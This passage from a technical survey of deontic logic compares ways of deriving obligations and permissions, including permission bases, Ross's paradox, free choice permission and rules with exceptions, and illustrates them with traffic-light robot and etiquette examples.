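| Inclusion | neither; then the rest, where a dog with a fence is better than a dog only and a fence only is incomparable with both | the dog or the fence |
| Counting | neither; fence only and dog with fence; dog only | the fence |
| Priority sequence (as numbered above) | neither; fence only; dog with fence; dog only | the fence |
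| CP-net | neither; fence only; dog with fence; dog only | the fence |

*Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2022) defines obligation and permission by comparing pairs of worlds that differ only in the facts A mentions, with A true in one world and false in the other. A is obligatory if it is possible and the A-world is strictly better in every such pair. A is permitted if it is possible and the A-world is at least as good in every such pair. For a conditional obligation, the comparison covers only worlds where the condition holds. Unlike best-world semantics, which uses only the top of the ranking, this test uses the whole ranking.

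The test's result can depend on wording. Suppose another town always prefers houses to have fences, but cares more about keeping dogs out. From best to worst, its ranking is fence only, neither, dog with fence, dog only. Adding a fence improves any house, so a fence is obligatory. "There is a fence, and if there is a dog there is a fence" is logically equivalent to "there is a fence", but it mentions dogs, so the test no longer holds the presence of a dog fixed. It must now compare a fenced house that has a dog with a house that has neither. The second is better, so the reworded duty fails. Loreggia and colleagues offer a variant that holds fixed every fact on which the truth of A does not depend, so rewording makes no difference.

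CP-nets can also distinguish an explicit permission from the absence of a rule. In Calegari and colleagues' example of a town, a rule allows people to have a cat or not, but no rule mentions bobcats. John thinks this means he may keep one, while the mayor thinks he should have asked. Calegari and colleagues represent the permission about cats by making houses with and without a cat equally good, and the lack of a rule about bobcats by making houses with and without a bobcat incomparable.

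Their truth condition for obligation produces conflicting obligations when worlds are incomparable. It makes A obligatory if no world without A is at least as good as the otherwise matching world with A. Matching worlds with and without a bobcat are incomparable, so neither is at least as good as the other, and both keeping a bobcat and not keeping one are obligatory. Loreggia and colleagues avoid this in the later article by requiring a total ordering and treating unregulated matters as indifferent, but this removes the distinction between cats and bobcats.

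### Starting from a list of permissions

*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, by Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, centers on that distinction. Their system is for machine agents that may act only if permitted. It starts from a finite list of permissions, called the *permission base*.

- *Explicit permission*: A is explicitly permitted if A is on the list. Only the exact wording counts, so listing A does not list "A or A".
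- *Ordering*: one world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed sentence that the other satisfies.
- *Implicit permission*: P(B/A) follows Bengt Hansson's rule, with "best" read as maximal.

The ordering is Kratzer's, with a list of permissions in place of ideals. In the most general version each world can have its own list, but the system described here uses the same list in all worlds. Ross's inference is still valid for implicit permission, but not for explicit permission.

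An ordering of this kind is reflexive and transitive but usually not total. It also satisfies the limit assumption automatically. Each step to a strictly better world adds at least one satisfied sentence, so with n sentences on the list, a sequence of successively better worlds has at most n + 1 members.

Explicit permissions produce implicit ones. If A is on the list and can be true together with a condition C, then P(A/C) holds. The proof starts from a world where A and C are both true. If that world is not maximal among the C-worlds, there is a better C-world that is. Because A is on the list, it is true in every world at least as good as the first, including the maximal one. It follows that A is also permitted given C when the list contains "if C, then A" and A and C can be true together.

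Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that their system is a conservative extension of Åqvist's F with cautious monotony. A formula that does not mention explicit permission is valid in their system exactly when it is a theorem of that older logic. One half of the proof is easy, since every ordering computed from a list is smooth and therefore satisfies the older logic's laws.

For the other half, they show that every reflexive and transitive ordering of finitely many worlds comes from some list. For each world u, they put on the list a new sentence that is true in exactly the worlds at least as good as u. If w is at least as good as v, then by transitivity w satisfies every listed sentence that v satisfies. If it is not, then the sentence for v is true in v, by reflexivity, but false in w. Finite models are enough, because any formula that is not a theorem of the older logic fails in one of them.

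So computing the ordering from a list does not change which laws hold, and rational monotony is still not one of them. The proof does not show that a person would easily find the right list, because its invented sentences already encode the ranking.

### What follows from an unfinished list

Ciabattoni and colleagues derive permissions from premises about which sentences are on the list and which situations are possible. These premises leave open whether the list contains other sentences, so a permission is derivable only if it holds whatever else is on the list.

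Ordinary prohibitions almost never follow from such premises. Suppose p is on the list. A longer list might also contain q, and a world with q but not p could then be maximal, so one cannot derive that not-p is forbidden. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore define weaker notions:

- B is *defeasibly prohibited* given A if P(not-B/A) is derivable and P(B/A) is not.
- B is *defeasibly obligatory* given A if P(B/A) is derivable and P(not-B/A) is not.
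- B is *tacitly permitted* given A if B is not defeasibly prohibited given A.

"Defeasibly" means that additional premises can cancel the result. The definition of prohibition needs both parts because otherwise, if neither B nor not-B were derivably permitted, both would be prohibited.

Explicit, implicit and tacit permission correspond to three kinds of permission that Sven Ove Hansson distinguished. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not act on a tacit permission alone, because it may only mean that nobody considered the matter.

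### A robot at a traffic light

Their example is a mobile robot with two explicit permissions:

- If the light is green, the robot crosses.
- If the light is green or flashing orange and no vehicle is approaching from the right, the robot crosses.

The premises add that the light is always exactly one of red, green and flashing orange, and that the robot can cross when the light is green and nothing is coming from the right. We can then derive permission to cross on green, and permission to cross given that the light is not red and no vehicle is coming from the right. We cannot derive permission to cross on red or, without further information, on flashing orange.

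The possibility premises do not guarantee that the robot can cross on orange, so permission to cross on orange when no vehicle is coming cannot be derived either, although the designer clearly meant to grant it. Adding the premise that such a crossing is possible fixes this.

The result for red depends entirely on the permission to cross being underivable. In the ranking computed from exactly these two permissions, crossing and waiting on red tie for best, because both permissions are conditionals about green or orange lights and so are automatically true when the light is red, whatever the robot does. That ranking therefore permits the robot to cross on red if it is physically able to. The permission is underivable only because the premises leave open that the list contains something against crossing, or that crossing on red is impossible. A programmer who takes the list as complete and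 reads permissions from the computed ranking will get a robot that may run red lights. The robot has to act only on permissions derivable from the premises, even if others are true in that ranking.

Even so, crossing on red is not defeasibly prohibited, because permission to wait on red is not derivable either.

| Act | Is permission derivable? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cross on green | yes | defeasibly obligatory |
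| Wait on green | no | defeasibly prohibited |
| Cross on red | no | only tacitly permitted |
| Wait on red | no | only tacitly permitted |

At a red light, a robot that does only what is derivably permitted can neither cross nor wait. If a red light is possible, the logic guarantees that at least one of the two is permitted, but does not determine which. The designer should therefore also list "if the light is red, the robot does not cross" and add the premise that the robot can wait at a red light. Permission to wait on red can then be derived, but permission to cross still cannot, so crossing on red is defeasibly prohibited.

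### Permissions that become duties

The robot's duty to cross on green reflects a general feature of the system. In one example, Ciabattoni and colleagues list only p and assume that p is possible. Permission for p is then derivable but permission for not-p is not, so p is defeasibly obligatory. If they also list not-p and assume that it is possible, both are permitted and p is no longer obligatory.

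This conflicts with the usual understanding of permission, on which someone who may smoke does not have to. The duty arises because the ordering treats a listed sentence as an ideal, so making it true can only raise a world's rank or leave it unchanged. If p is the only sentence on the list, every maximal world is a p-world, and p is obligatory in Hansson's ordinary sense as well.

The effect is dangerous for the robot. Suppose the light is green but a vehicle is approaching from the right, and the robot is physically able to cross. "If the light is green, the robot crosses" is on the list and can be true in this situation, so the robot may cross. Permission to wait cannot be derived, so the robot has a defeasible obligation to drive in front of the vehicle. The other listed permission only grants a permission when there is no vehicle, so it does not restrict the robot here.

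To let the robot choose on green, the designer must also list "if the light is green, the robot does not cross". The two sentences about green would look contradictory as rules, but as permissions they give the robot both options, if both are possible. Worlds where the robot crosses and worlds where it waits then satisfy different sentences and may be incomparable. This reverses the convention of Calegari and colleagues, in which an explicit choice makes worlds equally good and the lack of one makes them incomparable.

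Listing both sentences has the side effect of defeasibly prohibiting green lights. Both sentences are true together only if the light is not green. If we move up the ranking from any world where the light is red to a maximal world, both sentences must still be true there, so the light is still not green. "The light is not green" is therefore derivably permitted, but "The light is green" is not, because no maximal world has a green light in the ranking computed from this list alone.

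That hardly matters for a robot that does not control the lights. But suppose a designer wants to leave open whether the robot lifts a box in the storeroom, and so lists both "if the robot is in the storeroom, it lifts the box" and "if the robot is in the storeroom, it does not lift the box". By the same argument, the robot is defeasibly prohibited from being in the storeroom. The designer can cancel this prohibition by also listing "the robot is in the storeroom". Being in the storeroom, not being there, lifting the box and not lifting it are then all derivably permitted.

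A conditional choice therefore requires three entries on the list, plus premises that the relevant situations are possible. The writer has to permit waiting, refraining and staying away as deliberately as acting, because leaving an entry out does not leave the agent free and may turn a permission into a duty.

### Changing a rule

The simplest change is to add a fallback rule at the end of a priority sequence. Suppose a legal code contains only "no murder", which gives two levels, and the legislator appends "if there is a murder, it is gentle". The upper level stays the same, and the lower level splits into gentle and violent murders. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that you can get the same result by changing the ranking directly, moving every world where the new condition is true above every world where it is false and keeping all other comparisons.

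Adding a rule to an unstructured list can have less welcome effects. Under inclusion, a new rule can only break ties or make worlds incomparable. Suppose the mayor adds "there must be a fence" to her three original rules. No house can now satisfy all four. A house with neither a dog nor a fence, a house with only a fence, and a house with both each break exactly one rule, different in each case, so all three states are maximal and dogs have become permissible. The mistake would be easier to see in a CP-net, because one row would have to rank a fence both above and below no fence.

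Merging two codes has the same effect as joining their lists. In the merged ranking, one world is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good under both codes. Van Benthem and colleagues imagine one code that requires any murder to be gentle and another that requires it to be quick, when no murder can be both. Gentle and quick murders are then incomparable. They present this as a conflict of duties, but under Hansson's rule with maximal worlds, a murderer must kill either gently or quickly and may do either.

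Permissions can also change a list of duties. If the law forbids killing and a legislator wants to allow killing in self-defense, van Benthem and colleagues say the legislator can either replace "no killing" with "no killing except in self-defense", or keep the ban and append "if there is a killing, it is in self-defense". They prefer the second, because giving up the ban seems too radical. But the appended condition only makes killing in self-defense the least bad kind of killing. Someone who does it has still broken the law, which is not what such a permission normally means. With the replacement, some of the best worlds include killing in self-defense, so it is permitted.

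Neither method covers another use of permissions that van Benthem and colleagues take from the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin. A higher authority may permit something that nobody has forbidden, in order to limit what lower authorities can forbid later.

Adding an entry to a permission base can cancel defeasible duties and prohibitions, but it never cancels a permission that was already derivable, because derivable permissions hold whatever entries are added later. So if a designer finds that the robot is permitted to cross in front of a vehicle, adding "if a vehicle is approaching from the right, the robot does not cross" will not fix the problem. The new entry permits the robot to wait, but the robot is still permitted to cross.

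The designer has to delete "if the light is green, the robot crosses". The remaining entry still permits crossing on green when no vehicle is coming, but permission to cross in front of a vehicle can no longer be derived. If the list also includes the new entry about vehicles, and we add the premise that the robot can wait, such a crossing becomes defeasibly prohibited. Ciabattoni and colleagues leave a general theory of adding, retracting and revising permissions to future work.

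## Ross's paradox and free choice in the different systems

Ross's paradox arises whether someone ranks the worlds by hand or computes the ranking from a list of rules. In best-world semantics, both of Ross's inferences, for obligation and for permission, are valid for every ranking, because any world where you mail the letter is also one where you mail it or burn it. If you mail it in all the best worlds, as obligation requires, or in at least one, as permission requires, then you also mail it or burn it in those worlds. This argument uses no property of the ordering, so giving up transitivity or totality does not block the inferences. They are also valid under the rules of Burgess and of Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis.

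Giving up agglomeration, the law that OA and OB imply O(A and B), does not avoid Ross's paradox. Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic, the starting point of *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), assigns to each world a family of sets of worlds. A is obligatory if the set of all A-worlds belongs to the family. Duties can conflict, because the family may contain two sets with no world in common. But if a set belongs to the family, so does every set that contains it. A duty to mail the letter therefore still implies a duty to mail or burn it, because the worlds where you mail or burn it include all those where you mail it.

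A ranking makes the derived duty less harmful. In SDL, "you ought to mail it today or burn it" is equivalent to "it ought to be that, if you do not mail it today, you burn it", which looks like an instruction for people who miss the deadline. In best-world semantics, that instruction would be O(burn it/do not mail it today). This is false in the letter example, because the best world where you do not mail the letter today is the one where you mail it a week late. Strengthening the antecedent would bring the instruction back, because the duty to mail the letter today or burn it would then also hold on the condition that you do not mail it today, and in that case only burning it fulfils the duty.

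### Valid but misleading

One reply to Ross is that the inference is valid and only its conclusion is odd to say. Anyone who knows that you ought to mail the letter can tell you so in fewer words. If they say "mail it or burn it" instead, you will assume they mentioned burning for a reason, presumably that burning would also do. This assumption comes from what we expect of helpful speakers, not from what the sentence means. The same is true of statements of fact. If the letter is in the drawer, it follows that it is in the drawer or on the moon, but nobody would say this to someone looking for it.

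If the reply is right, a speaker should be able to cancel the suggestion by adding something. A clerk who has forgotten half the instructions can say, "You ought to mail the letter or burn it, but I can't remember which." This is a sensible remark, and no one would take it to mean that burning the letter is fine.

*A semantics for obligations* (2008) gives a sharper version of the paradox, in which you ought to post a letter and also ought to water the plants. By closure, you ought to post the letter or not water the plants, which the paper calls "obvious nonsense". The paper accepts some disjunctive duties, such as the duty to call an ambulance or give first aid after an accident. But in the letter example, not watering the plants breaks another duty.

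However, the nonsense depends on the wording. "You post the letter or do not water the plants" is logically equivalent to "if you water the plants, you post the letter". If someone must both post the letter and water the plants, a duty to make that conditional true sounds pedantic but not absurd. This favors the pragmatic reply, at least for anyone who thinks that equivalent sentences have the same deontic status.

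The reply works well for an agent that checks whether an option fulfils all its obligations, because mailing the letter also fulfils every disjunction that follows from mailing it. It works less well for permissions. A robot that has "mail it or burn it" among its permissions may conclude that it can choose either, and burn the letter. No speaker misled the robot, so an account of how speakers mislead does not help its designer work out what to change.

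*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* denies that there is a paradox. In answer set programming, a kind of logic programming, every conclusion needs a rule that supports it, and no rule supports adding "or burn it". But the program expresses the duty to mail the letter as a constraint that rules out any model in which you do not mail it, and "you mail it or burn it" is still true in every model that remains.

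### Giving up closure

A second reply is that obligation should not be closed under consequence. Sven Ove Hansson considers six ways of ranking actions by their best and worst cases, and only maximax, which uses only best cases, preserves closure. Ross's inferences fail in the other five.

Hansson can often recover the harmless inferences that Prakken and Sergot want to keep, such as the one from a ban on killing to a ban on killing by strangling. If killing is forbidden and killing by strangling ranks no higher, then killing by strangling is forbidden too. But this depends on the ranking someone has chosen, and under a bad one, killing could be forbidden while killing by strangling is permitted.

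Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, discuss a more radical proposal, on which the only obligation is to do one of the ideal acts. In the letter example, the only duty is to mail the letter today and leave it sealed. The proposal therefore rules out a duty to mail or burn the letter, but also a duty simply to mail it. They object that rules often refer to particular duties. For example, a law might give a certain legal status to every company that has two specified obligations, and that law would never apply if each company had only one large obligation.

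### Free choice and the collapse

Von Wright drew attention to free choice permission in 1968 with the example "you may work or relax", read as permission to do either. Under the free choice principle, this reading becomes a law, so P(A or B) implies both PA and PB.

The law is not valid in best-world semantics. In the letter example you mail the letter in the best world, so "mail it or burn it" is permitted, but burning it is forbidden. One could add the law as an axiom, but this has a disastrous result, which Governatori and Rotolo derive in four steps:

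1. A implies "A or B", by propositional logic.
2. So PA implies P(A or B), by closure for permission.
3. P(A or B) implies PA and PB, by free choice.
4. So PA implies PB.

B can be anything, so if any one thing is permitted, everything is. Then no act is obligatory, because not doing it is also permitted. The derivation needs only free choice and closure for permission, so it does not depend on defining permission as the absence of a contrary duty.

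Ross's inference and free choice conflict when one act is permitted and another is forbidden. Ross's inference implies that the disjunction of the two acts is permitted, and free choice then implies that each act is permitted, including the forbidden one. A logic with both laws therefore cannot permit one act while forbidding another.

In best-world semantics, B can even be a contradiction. The unrestricted free choice law would then make a contradiction permitted, but no contradiction is ever permitted because no world makes one true. The law is therefore inconsistent with Åqvist's system F and every stronger system. Restricting it to possible acts removes the inconsistency, but every possible act is still permitted. If each world has a sentence true only there, every world must then be among the best, so no world is better than any other.

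Under four of Hansson's rankings (all except maximax and maximin), a disjunction is permitted if both its parts are permitted, and forbidden if both are forbidden. This follows from agglomeration and disjunctive division (the law that O(A and B) implies OA or OB), which all four validate. If only one part is permitted, the result depends on the ranking and the cut-off. In the numerical letter example with a cut-off of −6, "mail it or burn it" is permitted although burning is forbidden, so free choice fails. "Leave it or burn it" is forbidden although leaving it is permitted, so Ross's inference also fails.

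Even without closure, free choice can produce unwanted permissions. "You order soup" is equivalent to "you order soup and pay, or you order soup and do not pay". If equivalent sentences have the same status, free choice turns permission to order soup into permission to order it and not pay. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also uses the example of a diner who must pay the bill, and finds that free choice causes an explosion of permissions even when no disjunction comes from weakening a stronger statement. One could deny that equivalent sentences have the same status, but Governatori and Rotolo think the drawback is too serious, because the logic might then fail to detect that a duty to do A or B conflicts with a duty to do neither.

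Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five language models, including GPT-4o, in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The models tended to accept the step from "you may learn to sing" to "you may learn to sing or dance", and also the step from "you may travel to Japan or France" to "you may travel to Japan". Together, these two patterns allow any permission to be derived from any other.

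A later test by Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, separates the models more clearly. It gave open-weight models 20 problems for each pattern of inference. Models trained to reason at length mostly followed SDL, rejecting Ross's inference for "ought" in 12.5% of cases and accepting free choice in 36.3%. Ordinary models told to reason step by step rejected Ross's inference in 50% of cases and accepted free choice in 80%. When told to use strict formal logic, most models followed SDL almost completely, while an instruction to follow everyday usage had only a partial effect. Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday answers from the literature on these inferences and had not yet checked them against ordinary speakers' judgments.

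### What "or" means after "may"

The pragmatic reply also applies to free choice. If a host knew that only tea was available, saying "you may have tea or coffee" would be unhelpful, so the guest infers that both are available. Here too the speaker can cancel the inference by adding "but I don't know which". Researchers still dispute exactly how listeners draw the inference.

Shubert (2019) argues instead that, in situations of choice, "may A or B" should be translated directly as "may A and may B". This translation is hard to extend to prohibitions. "You may not have tea or coffee" normally forbids both drinks, but the denial of "you may have tea and you may have coffee" means only that at least one of them is forbidden. The weak reading, on which the disjunction is permitted if at least one of the drinks is, gives the right result. Someone who prefers the direct translation has to say that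 a prohibition is not a situation of choice and that "or" therefore works differently there.

Van De Putte's *Free choice permission in STIT* defines free choice between A and B as permission to do A without B and permission to do B without A. (STIT, for "seeing to it that", is a family of logics of agency.) Suppose a waiter tells Jane that she may take an apple or a pear. On this definition, she may take just the apple and she may take just the pear, but it does not follow that she may take both.

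This definition bases its permissions on John Horty's notion of "ought to do", but one can also use it in best-world semantics. Jane has a free choice if she takes only the apple in one of the best worlds and only the pear in another. P(A or B) does not imply that two such worlds exist, so the collapse does not follow, and the rule-writer has to state the two permissions separately.

### Permission for every way of doing something

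A third reply to Ross is that SDL's notion of permission is too weak to guide action. It permits an act when at least one way of doing it is acceptable, so knowing that an act is permitted does not tell you how to do it acceptably. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) compares this notion with a stronger one that Johan van Benthem formalized in 1979. Let d mean that all normative demands are met.

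- *Weak permission*: it is possible that A and d are both true.
- *Strong permission*: necessarily, if A is true, so is d.

When d is true in exactly the best worlds, A is weakly permitted if some A-world is among the best, and strongly permitted if all A-worlds are.

Free choice holds for strong permission because the ways of doing "A or B" include every way of doing A and every way of doing B. If all of them are acceptable, A and B are each strongly permitted. Ross's inference for "may" fails because every way of mailing the letter can be acceptable while burning it is not. The second step of the collapse is therefore invalid.

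Hansson's maximin ranking produces the same kind of permission. It ranks an act by its worst case, and the worst case is above the cut-off exactly when every case is. This makes the system's "ought" strange, because Hansson keeps the usual definition, on which A is obligatory if not-A is not permitted. A therefore becomes obligatory as soon as one way of not doing it is unacceptable. For instance, you ought to leave the letter on the desk because one way of not leaving it there is to burn it. A logic with strong permission needs a separate definition of obligation, such as the one in best-world semantics.

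Strong permission is also very hard to obtain. In the four-world letter example, mailing the letter today is obligatory but not strongly permitted, because you could open it first. Ordering soup is not strongly permitted in any restaurant, because you could order it and leave without paying. If taking an apple or a pear is strongly permitted, so is taking both, since that is one way of taking an apple.

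Asher and Bonevac (2005), in *Free choice permission is strong permission*, weaken the requirement. They observe that further information can defeat a free choice inference, and define permission by a conditional that tolerates exceptions. Roughly, A is permitted if doing A normally brings no sanction. Ordering soup and leaving without paying is not a normal way of ordering soup, so it does not count against the permission to order soup.

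Governatori and Rotolo object that in this system "you ought not to play a trump" and "you are not permitted to play a trump" are no longer equivalent. The first means that playing a trump normally brings a sanction. The second means only that playing one does not normally avoid a sanction. The system also treats some logically equivalent sentences differently.

The meaning of "every way" is less clear when the outcome depends on other people. In Shi's example, a factory may dump any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish survive. The fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams a day, and a factory upstream could dump up to 60. The permission could cover every amount that the fish might survive (up to 100 grams), or only the amounts that guarantee their survival (up to 40 grams). Free choice is valid on both readings, so the factory's owner cannot use it to decide which one the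 regulator meant.

### A guarded principle

Governatori and Rotolo prefer to restrict free choice. They distinguish acts that are merely not forbidden from acts that some norm explicitly permits. (They call the second kind "strongly permitted", in a different sense from Shi's.) Suppose a norm explicitly permits "A or B":

- If A is forbidden, B is explicitly permitted.
- If neither A nor B is forbidden, each is explicitly permitted.

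In one example, etiquette allows dinner guests to eat or to talk but forbids talking while eating. With unrestricted free choice, a guest who is eating is both permitted and forbidden to talk. With the guarded version, talking is forbidden and only eating is permitted.

They also show why a logic should derive the separate permissions. In their example, a shop lets customers exchange badly fitting clothes or get a refund, and a customer who uses the permission to exchange must return the clothes in the original package. If the logic derives only that the customer may "exchange or get a refund", the duty to use the original package never arises.

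The guarded principle adds nothing to a logic with only one kind of permission, because "not forbidden" then means "permitted" and the second rule reduces to the claim that A and B are permitted if they are permitted. If explicit permission is closed under consequence, a mild form of the collapse returns. An explicit permission for A yields one for "A or B", and the guarded principle then yields one for B whenever B is not forbidden. No forbidden act becomes permitted, but explicit permission no longer differs from the mere absence of a prohibition.

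An agent that chooses among complete options needs none of these principles. When a description settles every relevant detail, there is only one way to carry it out, so weak and strong permission coincide. In the letter example, the robot looks up "mail it today, sealed" and "burn it unopened" and finds that the first is permitted and the second forbidden, so it never has to interpret "mail it or burn it". However, rule-writers rarely describe options this fully.

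### Ross and free choice in a permission list

In the permission-list system of Ciabattoni and colleagues, Ross's inference fails for explicit permission but holds for implicit permission. The failure makes little difference in practice, because any listed act that is possible is also implicitly permitted. If "mail the letter" is on the list and you can mail it, you are implicitly permitted to mail it, and therefore also to mail it or burn it.

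Ciabattoni and colleagues give an example in which the disjunction is not even implicitly permitted, but the example contains only one world, and the listed act does not happen there. The list therefore avoids Ross's conclusion completely only for acts that the agent cannot perform. For every other listed act, an agent that acts on implicit permissions will still derive permission for the disjunction.

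The inference also holds for their defeasible obligations. Suppose mailing the letter is defeasibly obligatory, so that permission to mail it is derivable and permission not to mail it is not. Permission to mail it or burn it is then also derivable. Permission to do neither is not derivable, because it would imply permission not to mail the letter. So "mail it or burn it" is defeasibly obligatory.

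Free choice is not a theorem of the system. Ciabattoni and colleagues formalize it in two ways, which in the simplest case are:

- If "tea or coffee" is on the list, "tea" and "coffee" are on it as well.
- If "tea or coffee" is on the list, tea and coffee are each implicitly permitted.

Neither follows from their definitions. The first doesn't because only the exact wording counts. The second doesn't because other entries can rule coffee out. If the list contains "tea or coffee" and "no coffee", having only tea satisfies both entries and having coffee satisfies one, so when having only tea is possible, coffee is not permitted. If the coffee machine is broken, coffee isn't permitted whatever the list contains, because no possible world includes it.

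Ciabattoni and colleagues show that one can safely add either principle as an assumption. Suppose the list contains "tea or coffee", "tea" and "coffee", and the guest can have exactly one of tea, coffee and wine. Having tea and having coffee are both maximal, and each satisfies an entry that the other does not. Having wine satisfies no entry, so it is worse than both and is not permitted. Both principles hold here without a collapse, because a list that contains "tea" need not contain "tea or wine".

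A designer who wants to offer a real choice still has to word the entries carefully. Suppose the list contains just "tea" and "coffee", and the only other premises are that each is possible. We cannot derive permission to go without tea, since the guest might be able to have both drinks, and the same is true of coffee. Each drink is therefore defeasibly obligatory.

Van De Putte's definition suggests "tea without coffee" and "coffee without tea" as better entries. If both are possible, the guest is permitted to have tea, to have coffee, to go without tea, and to go without coffee. "Tea or coffee" is still defeasibly obligatory, so permitting the guest to decline both requires a third entry, "neither tea nor coffee", and the premise that declining both is possible.

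The list containing only "tea" and "coffee" also shows that agglomeration fails for defeasible obligations. Each drink is obligatory, but having both is not, because the premises do not settle whether having both is possible. In the table, "yes" means that the law holds in general.

| System | Ross for "ought" | Ross for "may" | Free choice | Agglomeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | yes | yes | no | yes |
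| Best-world semantics (maximal or optimal) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rule of Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis | yes | yes | no | only with further conditions, such as a transitive and total ordering |
| Sven Ove Hansson, maximax | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sven Ove Hansson, maximin | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sven Ove Hansson, the other four rankings | no | no | no | yes |
| Permission list, explicit permission | does not apply | no | only if assumed | does not apply |
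| Permission list, implicit permission and the obligation defined from it | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Permission list, defeasible obligation | yes | does not apply | does not apply | no |

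## Rules with exceptions

Best-world semantics was built for people who have already broken a rule. It copes much less well with rules that have exceptions. The standard example, which John Horty introduced in 1993, consists of three rules of etiquette:

- The fingers rule: do not eat with your fingers.
- The napkin rule: put your napkin on your lap.
- The asparagus rule: if you are served asparagus, eat with your fingers.

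With f for "you eat with your fingers", n for the napkin and a for asparagus, these are O(not-f), On and O(f/a).

When the asparagus arrives, you should use your fingers and keep the napkin on your lap, because the asparagus rule conflicts with the fingers rule but not with the napkin rule. So O(n) should yield O(n/a), which is a case of strengthening the antecedent. A child who knows only the fingers rule would rightly apply it to asparagus too, so without the asparagus rule, O(not-f) should yield O(not-f/a). That conclusion must be withdrawn when the asparagus rule is added. Logics in which new premises can cancel old conclusions are called nonmonotonic. SDL and Åqvist's systems are monotonic.

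A deontic logic cannot simply drop strengthening, because every real dinner has details that the rules do not mention. If each new detail cancelled a duty, the duty would hardly ever apply.

### The prohibited exception

In best-world semantics, the fingers rule and the asparagus rule together forbid you to have asparagus. If one of the best worlds overall contains asparagus, it is also one of the best asparagus worlds, so by O(f/a) you eat with your fingers there. But by O(not-f) you do not eat with your fingers in any of the best worlds overall. So none of them contains asparagus, and O(not-a) holds.

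The argument doesn't rely on any property of the ranking, so changing the ranking cannot block it. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls the result the fallacy of the prohibited exception, because asparagus becomes forbidden only because a rule makes an exception for it. Horty (2014), in *Deontic Modals*, doubted that any ranking would solve the problem, since cold asparagus is hardly something that "should force us to consider nonideal worlds".

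The prohibition also blocks one way of extending the napkin rule to asparagus. Rational monotony derives O(n/a) from On if asparagus is permitted. Parent says that Goble, and van Benthem and colleagues, similarly treat acceptable cases of strengthening as inferences with a hidden premise, typically a permission. Here the hidden premise would be that asparagus is permitted, but the other two rules imply that it is forbidden.

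### The disappearing rule

A rule-writer can avoid the problem by putting the exception into the rule. In an example from *A semantics for obligations*, you should not pour water on library books, but you should if a book is on fire. The rule-writer can reword the first rule as "if the book is not on fire, do not pour water on it", but someone has to reword it again whenever a new exception turns up.

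In *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference*, Delgrande (2020) uses the ranking to handle exceptions. One world is at least as good as another if every rule that counts against the first also counts against the second. A broken rule does not count if a more specific, conflicting rule applies. Eating asparagus with your fingers then breaks no rule that counts, so it ties for best with eating something else with cutlery. (Delgrande's own example uses pizza instead of asparagus.) Asparagus is no longer forbidden, but you now eat with your fingers in some of the best worlds, so the general rule, O(not-f), is false. Deontic logicians call this loss of the general rule *drowning*.

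According to Delgrande's introduction, if you know only that you are eating out on a Thursday, the best outcome is not to eat with your hands. This conclusion does not follow in the formal system, because in some of the best Thursday worlds you eat pizza with your hands. To derive it, you have to add the premise that there is no pizza.

Parent's objection concerns compliance. A program can check for violations of the fingers rule only if the rule holds, and in this ranking it does not. Delgrande has a partial defense, since the aim was to find the best outcome in given circumstances, not to list obligations. In another of Delgrande's examples, a first-aid agent should give water to an overheated person unless the person is not fully conscious and might inhale it. If the agent knows only that the person is overheated, no duty to give water follows. That seems right if the agent can still check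 whether the person is fully conscious.

### Exceptions and violations

The asparagus rule has the same form as a contrary-to-duty obligation. "Don't eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers" looks like "There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white". Yet someone who eats asparagus with their fingers has done nothing wrong, while the owner of a white fence has broken the ban on fences. In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) say that an exception cancels a duty, whereas a violation only overshadows it.

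When someone has not done what a rule requires, we have to decide whether this is an exception or a violation. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, Van der Torre (2013) counts it as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the rule. The motive comes from law, where criminals should have as few chances as possible to excuse themselves by calling their case exceptional.

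That leaves "overrides" to define. In Parent's system, one obligation overrides another if three conditions hold:

- Given the known facts, nobody can do what both require.
- The overriding obligation is more specific, meaning that its condition implies the other's condition but not the reverse.
- What the other obligation requires is logically consistent with the overriding obligation's condition.

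Horty and Delgrande use the first two conditions. The last condition, from Tan and van der Torre, separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations, as it did for the rule about the fence's color. You can have asparagus without using your fingers, so the asparagus rule overrides the fingers rule. Without this test, "if you kill, kill gently" would override "do not kill", and a gentle murder would rank as high as no murder. Delgrande avoids that result only by writing the rule as "if you kill, be gentle", which does not conflict with the ban.

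The test's result depends on wording, because the test uses only logical form, not known facts. Suppose a town bans fences and adds that any picket fence must be a white picket fence. If the program has separate symbols for "fence" and "picket fence", then "no fence" is logically consistent with "there is a picket fence", even if the program also includes the fact that picket fences are fences. The picket fence rule then overrides the ban, and white picket fences no longer count as violations. To prevent this, the writer has to phrase the condition as "there is a fence and it is a picket fence".

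Exceptions that only permit something cause a different problem. Delgrande writes "if there is pizza, you may use your hands" as "if there is pizza and you use your hands, use your hands". Nobody can break this rule, but it still suspends the ban on using your hands, so with pizza both hands and cutlery are fine. This encoding doesn't work under Parent's definition. The new condition includes using your hands, which is inconsistent with the ban, so the permission looks like a contrary-to-duty obligation and does not override the ban. Parent leaves exceptions that are permissions for future work.

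### One ordering for what is normal, another for what is ideal

Parent keeps the general rule by assuming that people who state it have normal circumstances in mind. The system takes two lists, one of obligations and one of normality rules of the form "if A, then normally B". Each list produces its own ordering of worlds.

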